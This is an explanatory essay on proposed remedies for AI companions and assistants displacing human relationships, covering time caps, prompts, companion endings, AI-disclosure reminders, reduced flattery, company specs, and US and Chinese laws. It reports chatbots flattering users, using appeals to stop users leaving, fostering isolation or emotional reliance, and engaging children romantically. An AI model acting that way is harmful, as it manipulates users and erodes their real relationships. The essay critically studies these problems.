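Developers, researchers and legislators have proposed many ways to keep chatbots from replacing friends and family. Hardly anyone has tested whether these measures lead people to see more of each other. The nearest evidence comes from trials designed for other purposes, and its strength depends on which cause of displacement a measure addresses.

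### Limits on time

A limit on use addresses the simplest mechanism, in which AI takes up time that people would have spent together. The closest thing to a test is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks met others in person more often. But a daily limit is much milder than giving up AI, and the participants were paid volunteers. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to a limit and then measured how often they met others.

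A generous cap would do little for most users. From July 2027, California will limit minors to two hours a day by default. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes a day won't notice. One who chats for three hours would get an hour back, and the gain in human company would depend on the diversion ratio:

60 minutes × 0.1 = 6 minutes

60 minutes × 0.5 = 30 minutes

The heaviest users could therefore gain a useful amount of time with people, unless they just switch to another app. California's daily cap limits total time on each company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can open a competitor's. A cap also doesn't prevent functional substitution, because a five-minute chat can remove the wish to call a friend.

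### Prompts, introductions and endings

A chatbot could counter functional substitution by suggesting that the user call a particular friend, or by helping to arrange a meeting. No published trial seems to have tested either feature separately. The best related evidence is Dunn and colleagues' finding that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI made people more likely to have that conversation, but a general prompt to see friends is much less specific than a rehearsal. The six-week trial of a wellness companion tested the whole app, so it can't show whether any single feature helped.

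Prompts to see friends could also backfire. Someone whose friends have drifted away may find the suggestion painful and switch to a chatbot that doesn't make it. Practical help seems more promising than advice because it makes seeing people easier. For example, finding an evening when four friends are all free is tedious, and an assistant could do it well. Researchers could test this by giving the feature to randomly chosen groups of friends and comparing how often groups with and without it meet.

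Assistants need a different remedy, since they may replace the small requests for help that people make to each other. Zhao and colleagues recommend that designers consider both how well AI completes tasks and how it affects connection and collaboration. An AI office assistant might answer a question and name the colleague who knows most about it. This idea is also untested, and busy colleagues may not welcome the referrals.

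Knox and colleagues suggest another approach, letting relationships with companions end. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if children neglected them, which upset the children. But some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could leave on similarly good terms once its user had made friends. Knox and colleagues expect that users might object vehemently to a companion programmed to die. A happier ending may not satisfy users either, since most of the people in Chen and Hiniker's study who broke up with their companions later went back to them. Yuan and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the app shows users what stage the relationship has reached, but they haven't tested it.

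### Reminders that it is a machine

Reminders that a companion is an AI are among the most common legal requirements, but they are probably one of the weaker remedies because most users already know this. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" but still worried about how the companion would cope if they could no longer talk to it.

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it. But a notice that they are talking to an AI may have much less effect on people who have seen it a hundred times.

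Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might not help, even if it makes the chatbot seem less human. Guingrich and Graziano predicted in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that a chatbot affects its user's human relationships more when it seems more humanlike. If they're right, making it seem less human would weaken its good effects as well as its bad ones. Their trial didn't test reminders, though, or randomise how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

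### Less flattery and later ratings

Reducing flattery has the best experimental support of these remedies, at least for improving the quality of relationships. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, less agreeable chatbots left people more willing to apologise. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, they left people more satisfied with their real-world interactions, but the trial found no increase in time spent with others. Less flattering chatbots may therefore improve people's relationships without increasing the time they spend together.

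Developers could also change what they reward in training, since instant ratings encourage flattery. They could ask users a month after a conversation whether it had helped, and train on those answers as they do on instant ratings. Knox and colleagues would call this serving second-order agency, meaning what people want to want. For example, a man who followed a chatbot's advice to cut off his brother could report that he now regrets it.

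Later ratings would still miss losses that people don't notice, such as slowly losing touch with friends. No developer seems to have published a test of whether training on later ratings changes how often users see other people.

### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to support users' ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone treats the model as a companion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows emotional support but asks Claude to show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Both documents describe how a model should talk, but neither is evidence that users see more of their friends as a result.

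Character.AI went further with minors, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by late November, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. Researchers could have compared users just under 18 with those just over to see whether teenagers who lost access spent more time with friends, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Companies earn more from subscriptions and advertising when people stay longer, so they have a reason not to send users away. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also describe a flirtatious character that xAI released in an app reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

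A company that voluntarily discourages heavy use may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that binds every company reduces that problem. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the state's new rules for minors. The reduced risk of losing customers to competitors may be one reason for its support.

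### American laws

The first American laws on companions deal mainly with self-harm and deception. California's SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours.

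New York's first law, in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires a similar protocol for self-harm. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), users of all ages must also be told at the start of an interaction and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Neither state's first law addresses displacement, except perhaps through the reminders to take a break.

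Both states have since passed stricter laws for minors that address some of the ways companions can displace human relationships. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits each session to one hour and caps daily use. It requires push notifications and most long-term memory to be off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

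California doesn't require companies to check whether children are losing friends. Before releasing a chatbot, companies must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination. A child who gradually stops seeing classmates may suffer none of these. The new law also removes SB 243's duties towards minors, apparently six months before most of their replacements take effect.

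New York's second law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars chatbots from flattering minors, implying a personal relationship with them or encouraging them to isolate themselves. It covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Penalties could include shutting a chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

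Of these American laws, this one comes closest to banning simulated friendship, but some of its rules could interfere with other remedies. A chatbot may not use personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. That makes it less like a friend, but it also means the chatbot can't ask a girl whether she ever called the cousin she mentioned last week. The law also doesn't stop teenagers from asking an assistant for help they would once have sought from classmates.

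The main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that it would also require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they aren't human, and that civil liberties groups consider its language too broad. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, and it then awaited a full Senate vote (Covington, 2026). Another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to concern about children relying on chatbots for companionship (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law. For adults, the GUARD Act's only protection against companions replacing people would be the notice that the chatbot isn't human.

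### China names the problem

Since July 2026, China has had rules that explicitly address AI companions displacing adults' human relationships. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not cater to users so much that they cause dependence and damage real relationships, or design a service to replace social interaction. They must let users leave easily and may not prolong the conversation to stop them, which would rule out many of the appeals to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

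The full text, translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Companies must assess the safety of their services, including how long people use them, but the required assessment doesn't cover users' relationships. Without that information, regulators will struggle to show that a service has damaged anyone's friendships. A company can also deny that its goal was to replace social contact. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, though regulators can order a service to close.

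The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. That makes sense if the concern is emotional dependence, but it means the rules don't cover much of the practical use that people gave up in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

### Is it paternalistic to steer adults towards people?

Many adults would say that whom they talk to is nobody else's business. A widower who enjoys talking to a chatbot hasn't asked for help with his social life. If he has nobody to call, a prompt to phone a friend could hurt him, and a strict limit could take away his only conversation that day. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects to blanket bans even for children, because children would lose access to beneficial tools.

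Companies already steer people by choosing whether a chatbot sends notifications and what it does when someone says goodbye. Removing pressure to stay leaves users free to talk for as long as they like, so the objection that regulation interferes with people's choices has little force against rules on notifications and farewells.

The objection has more force against limits and prompts, but companies could answer much of it by asking users what they want. Someone might choose a 30-minute limit, or ask the chatbot to encourage them to join a choir, and change their mind later. This respects the distinction Knox and colleagues draw between what people want now and what they want for themselves, and it leaves the decision to the user. But people who have lost interest in being with others are the least likely to ask for such help, so voluntary tools may miss some of those who would benefit most.

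Isolated people need different help, because they have no friends to return to. A companion could keep talking to them while suggesting a walking group or helping them write to a friend they've lost touch with. The evidence conflicts on whether companions are more likely to harm isolated people, which is a good reason not to take companions away from them. China's rules encourage companionship services for older people.

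Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that American law lets adults decide how close they get to an AI, except in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and protects their place in a network of relationships. The Chinese view takes account of the friend who loses company when someone stays in with a chatbot. But we don't normally think that a friend's loneliness entitles the state to limit how long someone reads or watches television. The measured effects of AI are small and nobody has shown that limits work, so there isn't yet a good case for imposing them on adults who don't want them.
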